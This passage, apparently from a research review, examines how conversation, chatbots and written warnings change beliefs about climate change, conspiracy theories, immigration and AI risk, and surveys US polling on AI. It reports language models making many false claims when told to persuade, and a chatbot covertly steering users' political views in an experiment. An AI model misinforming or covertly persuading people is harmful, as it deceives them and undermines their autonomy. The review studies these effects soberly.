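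The feedback loop that Goldberg and colleagues describe is weak. An extra standard deviation of discussion would lead to only 0.080 × 0.100 = 0.008 standard deviations of further discussion, so the loop could not keep concern growing by itself. The same increase in discussion predicted, through higher estimates of scientific agreement, only 0.025 standard deviations more belief that humans cause warming and 0.018 more worry. Increased discussion was also directly related to worry, but not to belief that warming is happening or that humans cause it.

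This is still not an experiment, so an interest in science could have led someone both to discuss warming in March and to read more about it by October. With only two surveys, the researchers also could not establish that people learned about the consensus before they changed their other beliefs.

If the finding is right, conversation changed beliefs mainly by spreading a simple fact, that most climate scientists agree about climate change. Friends talking about AI extinction risk can't pass on a similar fact, because experts have not reached that kind of agreement about it.

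### Children teaching their parents

*Children Can Foster Climate Change Concern Among Their Parents* (Lawson et al., 2019) came closer to assigning family conversations at random. The researchers recruited middle-school science teachers in coastal North Carolina and randomly chose which of them would teach a climate course with four classroom activities and an outdoor project. Pupils also interviewed their parents about changes in the weather. The researchers' only contact with parents was through surveys at the start and end of the school year. The analysis covers 292 parents from 238 families.

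On a scale from −8 to +8, concern about climate change rose 2.05 points more among children who took the course than among other children, and 4.29 points more among their parents than among parents in the comparison group. Parents in families that discussed climate change more often also became more concerned.

The parents' gain of 4.29 points on a 16-point range is far larger than any canvassers have achieved. Puzzlingly, it was also twice the gain of the children who had taken the course. In the researchers' model, each extra point of concern in a child goes with about 0.8 more in the parent. The children's gain would therefore explain only about 1.7 of the parents' 4.29 points, or somewhat more in some kinds of family, although Lawson and colleagues conclude that the effect on parents came entirely through the children's increased concern.

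Dropout is another problem. The researchers assigned 13 teachers to each group, but five soon withdrew because they had lost teaching time to Hurricane Matthew, and four of the five had been assigned to teach the course. Only 15 teachers stayed for both years. In the second year all the teachers used the course, so part of the comparison is between different school years. Only 43% of eligible households took part, and parents who cared about climate change may have been more likely to return the survey.

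The most widely repeated findings are that conservative parents and fathers changed most, and that daughters were more persuasive than sons. Lawson and colleagues report these differences as statistically significant, but each published estimate is less than twice its standard error, which normally means the difference is not significant.

Still, the parents' views changed over a school year rather than in the minutes after a message, and a child at home can return to a subject many times. The relationship between parent and child probably matters more than the messenger's age, since *Novel approach to delivering pro-environmental messages significantly shifts norms and motivation* found that children were no more effective than adults as spokespeople. A school course on AI could prompt the same kind of conversation at home, but AI risk has no equivalent of the local wildlife and threatened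 coast that the pupils in North Carolina could study.

### The spiral of silence

These conversations have an effect only if people start them. In the 1970s, the German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed that people keep quiet when they think their view is unpopular. Their silence makes the view seem rarer than it is, so more people keep quiet. She called this the spiral of silence.

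For example, suppose 60% of people are worried about a risk but only half of them say so, while everyone who is unworried speaks. Of the opinions people hear, 30 ÷ (30 + 40), or 43%, are worried ones, so the worried majority looks like a minority. If this discourages more worried people from speaking, so that only 40% of all worried people do, the share falls to 24 ÷ (24 + 40), or 38%.

People underestimate how many others share their concern about the climate. Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, asked 3,653 people in 11 countries to estimate how many people in their country believe that humans are at least partly responsible for climate change. The average estimate was too low in every country, with the gap ranging from 7.5 percentage points in Indonesia to 20.8 in Brazil. *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating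 popular climate policy support* reports that Americans underestimate national support for climate policy by nearly half.

This doesn't prove that silence is the cause. Geiger and colleagues note that people tend to underestimate large percentages and overestimate small ones on any subject. In *‘They Talk about the Weather, but No One Does Anything about It’*, a study of everyday conversations, only 2% of respondents said they avoided talking about climate change because it was too contentious or political. Some people may not admit to that, but many probably just have other things to talk about.

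If people stay silent because they misjudge others, telling them the true figure should make them more willing to speak. Geiger and colleagues showed a random half of their participants the actual percentage for their country. Among those who accepted human responsibility, willingness to express an opinion to strangers rose by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the 90% credible interval (−0.02 to 0.11) includes zero. Support for government action and willingness to change one's lifestyle did not change. In a follow-up with 219 Brazilians, those who saw the figure gave estimates 10.8 points higher than those who did not, so people had not simply ignored it.

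Barnfield (2026) found much the same thing over a longer period. According to the University of Exeter's *Learning about public consensus on climate change does little to boost people’s support for action*, participants still had a more accurate idea of public opinion two weeks later, but their own beliefs, policy preferences and intentions had not changed. At first they also thought climate policies were more feasible, but this effect faded. Messages about what other people do or think had less consistent effects in *Conformity to social norm interventions is not amplified in tighter nations*. None of the three messages increased belief in climate change. Two made people more willing to share climate information on social media, but one of those two also reduced the number of trees people planted in an online task.

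Correcting the misperception therefore seems to have little effect on beliefs, though it may make people slightly more likely to speak up. The results might differ for AI, since someone who has never heard a friend mention extinction risk could be more surprised to learn that others worry about it. Campaigners would first have to check that people underestimate others' concern.

To speak up about climate change, people may need a reason more than they need reassurance. In an experiment by Page and Ruebeck, described in J-PAL's *Climate Action Outreach by Democrats in an Online Network in the USA*, 31% of Democrats who accepted human-caused climate change emailed Congress when they had no audience. When the researchers promised to show each person's action to later participants and invite them to join in, 47% emailed. When later participants would learn of the action only after making their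 own decision, 44% emailed, so most of the increase came from simply having an audience.

The invitations made both Democrats and Republicans more likely to email Congress, but the effect was larger for Democrats. The senders also preferred to invite fellow Democrats, even when the researchers made invitations to both parties equally effective. If people who worry about AI behave similarly, encouraging them to talk may spread concern mostly among people who already share their politics.

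## Dialogue, evidence or a human being: which part persuades

A canvasser can't easily drop one part of a conversation without changing the rest. In Kalla and Broockman's immigration trial, for example, leaving out the stories also made the conversation much shorter. In recent experiments, researchers have tried to separate the parts by having people talk with a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

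### What a chatbot can hold fixed

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, compare a chatbot to a well-trained confederate, an assistant who plays a part in an experiment. Human confederates get tired, improve with practice and drift back to their favourite arguments. A chatbot can follow the same prompt thousands of times, and researchers can change a single line at a time. The chatbot also words its case differently for each person, so the result doesn't depend on one unusually good or bad text.

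Argyle and colleagues had GPT-4 argue against people's views on immigration (1,862 participants) or on teachers' political views in the classroom (1,819). Participants received one of four treatments:

- a single generic message
- a single message tailored to what they had said about themselves
- a six-turn conversation in which the chatbot gave reasons
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which the chatbot asked questions to draw out the person's own reasons for thinking differently

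To check that they had varied the format but not the argument, the researchers had a second model write a one-sentence summary of the argument each person had received. The summaries overlapped closely across the four formats, while the full texts clearly differed.

Chatbot experiments allow this kind of control, but their results may not apply to conversations between friends, because a chatbot in a survey window has no face or voice and participants do not have years of history with it.

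### Taking a conversation apart

The most detailed attempt to find out what makes conversations persuasive concerns conspiracy theories. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory, and that the effect was about the same size two months later. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) describes two experiments with 2,193 American adults that investigated why the conversations worked.

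Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explained why they believed it. A model turned this into a short statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The analysis included only people who gave a rating of at least 50. They then talked with a chatbot that argued against the theory, and rated the statement again.

In the first experiment, with 1,290 people, the researchers changed one feature at a time.

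| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 points |
| Chatbot told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 points |
| Much shorter replies | 13.8 points |
| Presented to the participant as a debate | 11.9 points |
| Participant warned that the AI would try to change their mind | 9.1 points |
| No facts, evidence or reasoning | 3.8 points |

Only the version without facts did clearly worse than the standard one. In that version, the chatbot still said the theory was false but relied on analogies, stories and appeals to emotion, such as asking people to think about the victims of the September 11 attacks. It made an average of 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

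The experiment also suggests that warmth contributed little to persuasion. When the researchers told the chatbot to inform rather than persuade, it did much less to build rapport, but belief fell just as far. Across conversations, one standard deviation more factual rebuttal was associated with a further 4.9-point fall in belief, and one standard deviation more citing of sources and experts with a further 3.2-point fall. The associations for rapport, storytelling and appeals to empathy were all close to zero. These relationships may not be causal, because the chatbot chose its tactics partly in response to the participant.

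The first experiment could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points, more than half of the standard effect, so presenting the conversation as a debate could have weakened the effect by a quarter without the experiment detecting it. Removing the facts also removed the sources, the precision and the reasoning, so we can't tell which of these mattered. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) raise another problem with this kind of test in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. Forbidding a model to use facts may also make it worse at everything else.

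In the second experiment, 903 people either had the standard conversation with the AI, read a single message from it, or chatted with it about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the conversation, 11.8 after the single message and 1.4 after the unrelated chat. Costello and colleagues estimate that the single message had 79% of the dialogue's effect, with a 95% interval from 58% to 101%. This is consistent with the dialogue being anywhere from no more effective than the message to 1.7 times as effective.

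However, the AI wrote the single message after reading the participant's own account of why they believed the theory, so it could respond to that person's reasons in a way that a leaflet or television advertisement cannot. The result therefore suggests that back-and-forth is largely unnecessary once a message addresses a person's own reasons. The researchers did not test a generic article, so the result doesn't show that one would have worked as well.

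Costello and colleagues also checked whether people were simply deferring to a machine. In data pooled with the 2024 experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but belief still fell by about 11 points among those whose trust was well below average. They also cite a 2025 experiment by Boissin and others in which participants who thought they were talking to a human expert changed their beliefs by a similar amount.

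### Dialogue against a static message

Findings on political opinions are less consistent. The largest study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. A 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points on a 100-point scale, and a conversation with the same model moved it 2.9 points more. With GPT-4.5, a later model, the message moved opinion by 6.9 points and the conversation moved it 3.6 points more. Hackenburg and colleagues report that conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message for GPT-4o and 52% more for GPT-4.5, although their GPT-4o figures work out at 48%.

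Argyle and colleagues found no such advantage. All their formats moved opinion by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, except that the motivational interview had no significant effect on views of immigration. They had expected the interview to work best, but it was often the weakest.

*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) added human persuaders to the comparison. In an experiment on immigration, some participants chatted with GPT-4o, some chatted online with another participant who held the opposite view, and some read a list of arguments. The human persuaders had the same list and earned a $1 bonus if their partner changed position. All three treatments were meant to move people towards the middle of a seven-point scale, and afterwards the groups did not differ significantly in how far they were from it.

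This does not establish that people, machines and text are equally persuasive. Each group had fewer than 300 people. The change after chatting with a human was not statistically significant on its own (p = 0.14), while the changes after the AI chat and the text were. Walter also had no untreated group in this experiment to measure how much views would have shifted by chance. Some movement towards the middle would have happened anyway, because people at the ends of a scale can only move inwards. The human persuaders were also amateurs typing to a stranger, not trained canvassers going door to door.

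| Study | Subject | Dialogue | Text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues | A conspiracy theory the person believes | Three AI messages, with replies | One AI message answering the person's own reasons | Text had 79% of the dialogue's effect |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | British political issues | Seven turns and nine minutes on average | 200-word AI message | Text had about two-thirds of the dialogue's effect |
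| Argyle and colleagues | Immigration, school teaching | Six turns, a few minutes at most | One generic or tailored AI message | No significant difference |
| Walter | Immigration | Live chat with an AI or a person | Full list of arguments | No significant difference |

The studies disagree less than their headlines suggest, because they emphasise different parts of a similar result. Costello and colleagues stress how much a single message achieves, and Hackenburg and colleagues how much a dialogue adds. In the British study, a text had two-thirds of the dialogue's effect, which is within the conspiracy study's interval of 58% to 101%.

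Argyle and colleagues could have missed an advantage of this size. If dialogue adds 40% to 50% to an effect of 2.5 to 4 points, it adds 1 to 2 points, and their experiments could reliably detect only differences above about 1.5 points. But their single messages sometimes did slightly better than the conversations, so their results show no sign of an advantage for dialogue.

The length of the text probably explains much of the rest. People can read 200 words in about a minute, whereas the British conversations lasted nine minutes. The chatbot could therefore present far more evidence, and its advantage may come from that extra material rather than from the exchange itself. In Walter's experiment, where the text contained every argument that the persuaders had, the dialogue had no detectable advantage. The same caution applies to Chen and colleagues' comparison with broadcasting. They found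 that conversations with AI models raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college fees by 20 percentage points, compared with 14 points for a campaign-style video, but the video lasted no more than a minute.

How much tailoring can add also depends on the subject. People believe conspiracy theories for many different reasons, and answering the wrong one doesn't help. On immigration, a short list of arguments covers most of what people say. Giving the model personal information about the participant added only about 0.4 points in the British study, and Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit from it. If most doubts about AI risk are variations on a few common ones, such as "we could just turn it off", a good article that answers them might do nearly as well as a chatbot.

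None of these four comparisons shows whether a dialogue's effect lasts longer than a text's. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again after a month, but they report the results only for conversations. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained, which implies a half-life of 20 to 24 days if the decline was exponential. Walter's month-long follow-up comes from a separate experiment on American support for Ukraine, which had no text condition. The chatbot's effect was still significant in the follow-up survey, which participants had no reason to connect with the first one. The size of that effect is harder to interpret because Walter had instructed the comparison chatbot to leave people more confident in their existing views.

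Effects on political opinion seem to fade faster than effects on conspiracy beliefs, possibly because people keep hearing political arguments in the news but seldom hear a new case for a conspiracy theory soon after learning why a piece of evidence for it is wrong. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* describes a preliminary test in which a chatbot that presented social media favourably shifted opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later. But Coppock and colleagues found that a newspaper article can also change opinion for a month, so dialogue is not the only way to produce lasting change.

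### More facts, and more false ones

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested eight strategies by giving the models different prompts. The most persuasive prompt, an instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence, moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt, "Be as persuasive as you can". Prompts for moral reframing (fitting the argument to the listener's values) and for deep canvassing did worse than the basic one. Across the strategies, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

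Many of those claims were wrong. The researchers used an AI system with web search to check 466,769 claims, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. They found that 81% of the claims were accurate. When they told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. The combination of model, training and prompt that they estimated to be the most persuasive moved opinion by 15.9 points, and 30% of its claims were inaccurate.

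The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Training another set of models on successful conversations made them more accurate without making them less persuasive. It is more likely that the models made false claims because they ran out of solid evidence when they had to produce 25 claims in a few minutes. Models released since 2025 may make fewer mistakes. A campaign about AI risk would still have to check what its chatbot tells people, since critics could use one invented statistic to discredit the whole campaign.

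More facts do not always make a chatbot more persuasive. In two experiments with 19,145 people, Chen and colleagues used the same fact-focused prompt with newer models and found no overall benefit. It made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT less so. With GPT-5, the fact-focused prompt moved 11% of people to the chatbot's side, compared with 20% for a plain request to persuade. Conversations with more named sources and numbers did not produce larger changes of opinion. In Walter's experiment, people reported larger changes when they had learned something new from a source they trusted, but each additional argument from the AI was associated with a slightly smaller change.

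These findings are compatible with the conspiracy experiments if people need some relevant evidence, but not much. A model given a plain prompt can still use facts. In *Just the Facts*, the chatbot with shorter replies made about a third fewer claims than the standard one and was at least as effective. Persuasion probably depends on whether the evidence answers the person's actual reason for believing something, which a count of claims doesn't measure.

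### A deep canvass without a canvasser

So far, stories and rapport appear to add little. That is hard to reconcile with deep canvassing, in which arguments had no detectable effect without stories. An experiment by largely the same team that studied conspiracy theories helps explain the conflict. In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues randomly assigned 1,108 American adults to talk with an AI about either immigration or smartphones, in conversations with the same structure.

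Immediately afterwards, people who had talked with the AI about immigration were less prejudiced (d = 0.12) and more supportive of policies that favour immigrants (d = 0.14). Five weeks later, during the 2024 presidential campaign, they still scored 2.6 points lower than the comparison group on a 100-point prejudice scale. These effects are about as large as those that human canvassers achieved, though the comparison slightly favours the AI because the canvassers' effects were first measured days after the visit.

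In the conversation transcripts, the strongest predictor of change was a sequence in which the AI asked about the participant's own experience of immigration, the participant said they had none, and the AI told a concrete story about an immigrant. Exchanges that contained only information did not predict change. These findings closely match the human trials in which hearing about one person's experience was enough, even though a chatbot has no immigrant friends or neighbours to talk about. Like the other transcript analyses, this one is correlational, and people who were open to changing their minds may have answered in ways that prompted the story.

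### Stories at the door, facts on the screen

The AI-led canvass shows that stories don't need a human teller, which rules out the simplest explanation of the puzzle. A better explanation is that different beliefs respond to different things. Whether the moon landings were faked is a question of fact, so evidence bears directly on it. Dislike of a group is partly a feeling, so a person can accept every statistic about crime or wages and still feel it. A story about one immigrant is poor evidence about immigration, but it gives the listener a particular person to feel differently about.

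This can't be the whole explanation, because arguments about immigration policy also did much better on screen, in Chen and colleagues' first experiment, than at the door.

There is only weak evidence that people are less defensive with a machine than with a stranger on the doorstep. Conspiracy believers changed their minds about as much when they thought they were talking to a human expert, and also when the researchers presented the conversation as a debate. A chatbot does have more knowledge, so it can respond in detail to almost anything a person raises, while a canvasser brings a few standard corrections. In Walter's experiment, AI chats contained a median of five arguments and human chats three, even though the people had a list in front of them. Costello and colleagues suggest that humans might do as well as the AI if they could supply comparable evidence.

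The setting probably accounts for more of the gap. A voter at the door has been interrupted and gives an opinion days later. A survey participant has agreed to read and reply for money, and gives an opinion on the exact policy under discussion minutes after reading the argument.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* compares a chatbot that covertly argued about universal basic income during eight weeks of everyday use with one openly persuasive conversation inside a survey. The open conversation shifted views by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as the covert persuasion. On a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation shifted answers by 21 percentage points and the covert persuasion by 1 point.

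Part of the reason is that 40% of the people assigned to the covert chatbot never saw it mention basic income, even after the researchers added features to steer conversations towards the economy. But the estimated effect on people who did receive its arguments was still only 0.07 standard deviations. The covert chatbot's arguments also had a median length of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 for the open one, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the setting from the effect of shorter arguments.

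Fading does not fully account for the difference between the doorstep and on-screen results. With a half-life of about three weeks, as in the British study, an effect of 0.36 would shrink to 0.29 after a week, while the full deep canvass on immigration had an effect of 0.11 on policy views after the same time. However, views on basic income are easier to change than views on immigration because fewer people hold firm opinions about it. AI risk is closer to basic income in that respect, which suggests that one attentive conversation could change views of AI risk considerably, at least for a while.

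Whether AI is likely to cause a catastrophe is also a question of fact, but the evidence is less one-sided than the evidence against most conspiracy theories. An honest account has to include the disagreement among experts, which could make it less persuasive. In Chen and colleagues' transcripts, people changed their minds less when the chatbot acknowledged uncertainty or trade-offs.

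## Public views of AI risk and the attempts to change them

Americans became more negative about AI during 2025 and 2026, while authors, campaigners and volunteers were trying to warn them about its dangers. Researchers have tested a few such warnings, mostly short texts, but have not checked whether the effects lasted.

### How American opinion moved

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys that used random samples. In every one, more people were negative about AI than positive, but the size of the gap depended on the question. Pew Research Center offered "equally concerned and excited" as an answer, and 37% chose it, while 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives, and 55% said more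 harm and 34% said more good.

Our World in Data (2026) notes that few sources on AI repeat the same questions over time, which is necessary to measure change. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the widest set of repeated questions for this period. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes towards AI became less favourable in 2026 after improving for two years, and Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* gives the figures. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) has yearly results since 2021.

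| Opinion | Pollster | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | Quinnipiac University | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs | Quinnipiac University | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) |
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | Quinnipiac University | 69% (April 2025) | 74% (March 2026) |
| AI does more harm than good | Gallup | 31% (2025) | Nearly 40% (May 2026) |
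| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Pew Research Center | 50% (2025) | 52% (June 2026) |

The share of people who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI hardly changed in the year when the other figures rose. Its large increase came earlier, from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared. One reason may be that someone who is already more concerned than excited can become much more worried without changing their answer.

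Quinnipiac's figures suggest that many people were forming an opinion for the first time. The share expecting more harm in daily life rose by 11 points, while the share expecting more good fell by only 4 and the share with no opinion fell by 7. These are net changes, so they don't show how many people switched in each direction, but they are consistent with many people having weak views or none.

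The questions above don't ask about extinction, but YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race. In spring 2023, 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The share was 43% that November (YouGov, 2023) and had fallen to 36% by late 2024 (MarketingProfs, *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*). It then rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June (YouGov, 2025), returning to its November 2023 level. The June poll had a margin of error of about 4 points. If the March poll's margin was similar, the margin for the difference is √(4² + 4²), or 5.7 points, so the 6-point rise is only just outside it.

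A Quinnipiac poll from September 2026, which Roser cites, found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Concern about extinction probably rose between mid-2025 and late 2026, but the 30-point difference between this result and YouGov's 43% is not a reliable measure of the increase. Quinnipiac's wording is easier to agree with than the statement that AI will end the human race, and Quinnipiac telephones random numbers while YouGov uses an online panel that people sign up for.

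People can also be concerned about extinction without thinking it likely or caring about it more than other issues. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

AP-NORC found that 64% of adults think AI is developing too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) breaks this result down by party. The poll has no earlier wave for comparison, but Pew Research Center (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026), Fox News and YouGov (2026) asked similar questions earlier in 2026.

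| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| Fox News, early 2026 (registered voters) | 60% | 30% | 6% | – |
| YouGov, May | 71% | 27% | 2% | – |
| AP-NORC, late September | 64% | 27% | 8% | – |

The Pew and AP-NORC figures are nearly identical, but Pew let people say they were not sure, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll gave an opinion. Among the 84% of Pew's respondents who gave an opinion, 75% (63 ÷ 84) said AI was advancing too quickly. The share of people holding that view could have risen, stayed the same or fallen from February to September, depending on how Pew's unsure respondents would have answered if pressed.

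The gap between the parties also varies with the question. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly, a gap of 22 points. In Pew's survey, the gap in concern was only 7 points. According to Labow, similar shares of both parties wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority. The Associated Press reports that about eight in ten adults called this extremely or very important. Americans may therefore be dividing by party over how fast AI should develop before they divide over loss of control.

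### What could have caused the change

The share of Americans who never used AI in everyday life fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% in November, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about one in four adults used chatbots daily by early 2026.

But people who use AI tend to like it more than people who don't. In YouGov's June 2025 poll, 32% of Americans used AI at least weekly, and 27% of those users expected it to harm society. Among all adults, 47% expected harm, which implies about 56% among those who used it less often or not at all. If weekly use caused the whole 29-point difference, a 10-point rise in weekly use should have reduced the share expecting harm by about 3 points. Instead, that share rose from 34% to 47% in the six months to June 2025. Perhaps people who already liked AI were the first to use it, or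 something else outweighed the effect of using it.

Familiarity may also strengthen feelings in both directions. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 50% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. The more knowledgeable group was also more likely to be very excited about AI, by 12% to 3%. Quinnipiac found that self-rated knowledge had barely changed over the previous year, so it is unlikely to explain much of the shift in public views.

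Fear for jobs fits some of the changes better. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting fewer jobs rose by 14 points over the same period that expected harm rose. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, also link young adults' growing concern to jobs. But YouGov's 2025 results don't fit this explanation. Concern about extinction rose that spring, yet the share of workers who expected AI to reduce jobs in their own industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025. In February 2026, 63% of Americans expected fewer jobs overall, about the same as in September 2025 (YouGov, 2026).

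People also fear less for their own jobs than for jobs in general. In March 2026, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of workers were concerned that it would make their own job obsolete. The impersonal impact hypothesis predicts this kind of gap if people learn about the danger mainly from the media. But many of the workers who weren't concerned could be right, since AI can eliminate a lot of jobs without eliminating theirs.

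The effects of books and news are harder to assess. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, came out in September 2025, between Quinnipiac's two polls, so it could have contributed to the increase. So could news reports about young people who died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that web searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until those reports appeared in late August 2025.

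The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, warning of human extinction. His resignation can't explain the rise in Quinnipiac's figures, which came six months earlier, and four of the five surveys in Roser's comparison had also finished before he resigned. AP-NORC interviewed people in late September, but without an earlier wave its results can't show whether the resignation made a difference. Leaders of AI companies were also calling for a slowdown that month, so even polls taken just before and after the resignation could not separate its effect from theirs.

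Better polling would not fully solve this problem, because media, conversation and experience influence one another. Suppose a nurse starts using a chatbot at work, becomes curious enough to read an article about Coxon's resignation, and mentions it to three colleagues, who start to worry. If the nurse had never used the chatbot, had missed the article or had kept quiet, the colleagues might not have worried. Each of the three causes could therefore be given full credit for the colleagues' worry, and the shares would add up to 300%. A pollster who asked the colleagues what had changed their minds would probably hear only about the conversation with the nurse.

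Questioning the same people repeatedly would help somewhat in finding out whether using AI changes people's views of it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) repeated some of its AI questions a few months apart in a panel survey that also records how much people use AI. Researchers could use data like these to check whether people who started using AI changed their views more than others did. They would still not know whether using AI was the reason, because nobody assigned people to use it.

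### Testing written warnings

Experiments can isolate the effect of a message, but only over a few minutes. In a May 2024 experiment, researchers randomly assigned Americans to read a mock news article of about 400 words on the benefits of AI, a matching article on its risks, or only a one-sentence definition of AI. On a seven-point scale, the article on risks made people 0.80 points more negative about AI's future effects on jobs, health care, education and other parts of life. The article on benefits made them only 0.40 points more positive.

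The warning had less influence on views about policy. It raised the importance people gave to federal regulation by 0.21 points, while the article on benefits did not reduce it. People who read the warning also agreed more strongly, by 0.31 points, that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI applications. This result is useful to campaigners for precaution, but the warning mostly described narrower harms, such as surveillance and students no longer learning to write.

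The trial also had a flawed comparison group. The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on either article, but the comparison group had no article to read. The people who remained in the article groups may therefore have been more attentive or more interested in AI than the comparison group. Because participants answered the questions straight after reading, the results do not show how long any changes lasted.

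Shorter warnings may do very little. In a 2021 experiment, Bingaman and colleagues showed some people a single sentence saying that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". Of them, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who read no such statement.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested longer warnings in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They mainly studied whether reading that AI "thinks" and "decides", rather than processes data, changes people's views of it, and found that it mostly does not. To check that reading anything could change views within one session, they gave another group extracts from three articles about catastrophic dangers, one of which compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. The analysis included 97 people from this group.

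The articles appeared to make views of AI's effect on society more negative and to lower confidence in safety testing. The data fit the first change about 147,000 times better than no change, and the second about 37 times better, as measured by Bayes factors. The evidence was inconclusive for loss of human control, the outcome closest to AI risk. The articles did not appear to change views about AI replacing human workers.

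Only the result about society is straightforward to interpret. For safety testing and loss of control, Hou and colleagues asked different questions before and after the reading, which could explain some of the change, or lack of it. They also compared the readers' answers only with those the same readers had given earlier, although another 718 people in the study had read neutral articles and could have served as a comparison group. They did not conduct a later survey.

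Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* reports larger effects from a pilot study of 100 people, 20 of whom were friends and family. Each read one of four short texts about catastrophic risk and then said whether it had changed their mind. The survey took about three minutes on average. 79% said they were more concerned and 81% more supportive of regulation.

The answer options made a positive result likely. People could choose "less concerned", "no change" or one of three degrees of "more concerned", so someone answering at random would have reported increased concern 60% of the time. People are also poor judges of how much their own views have changed, and a reader who had just been told about a catastrophe might find it awkward to report no reaction. Wilson did not compare these readers with a group that read something else, or question them again later.

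These experiments all used text, so they provide little evidence about the effects of a documentary or film. They show that views of AI are easy to change in the short term, as expected when opinions are weak. In earlier experiments on other subjects, about half of a similar change in views remained after ten days.

### The Harvard talk

The event in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* took place in March 2026. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, spoke for 13 minutes about the book's argument. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

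The rise in the median estimate from 50% to 70% overstates how much most people's estimates changed. Participants chose among seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the researchers used the midpoint of each, so a few people moving up one range was enough to raise the median by 20 points. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people whose answers the researchers could match, 29 gave a higher estimate afterwards, 6 gave a lower one and 54 gave the same one.

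Before the talk, 93% of the audience already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll that used the same wording. Participants also became more confident in their estimates, by 0.3 points on a five-point scale. This could matter more to a campaign than a higher estimate if people who are surer of their views are less likely to change them back.

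The finding that newcomers changed most is weaker than it seems, because the organisers asked people about their prior knowledge only after the event. Someone who had just learned a lot might decide they had known little before, which would produce the same pattern even if everyone had started with equal knowledge. Also, only ten people described themselves as experts, and none of them raised their estimates.

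People in the matched group also chose to complete both surveys. Another 40 people answered only the first, and some may have left because they were unconvinced. Soares, the main speaker, also co-wrote the analysis. The answers were anonymous, which reduces the pressure to please a speaker, but the study had no comparison group and no follow-up.

Even with both, the event would be a poor test of conversation. Two people talked on stage while about 180 listened, and few listeners could have asked a question in 13 minutes. Most of the audience heard objections and replies but could not raise objections of their own, so for them the event was more like a broadcast debate than a doorstep visit.

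### Canvassing for a candidate

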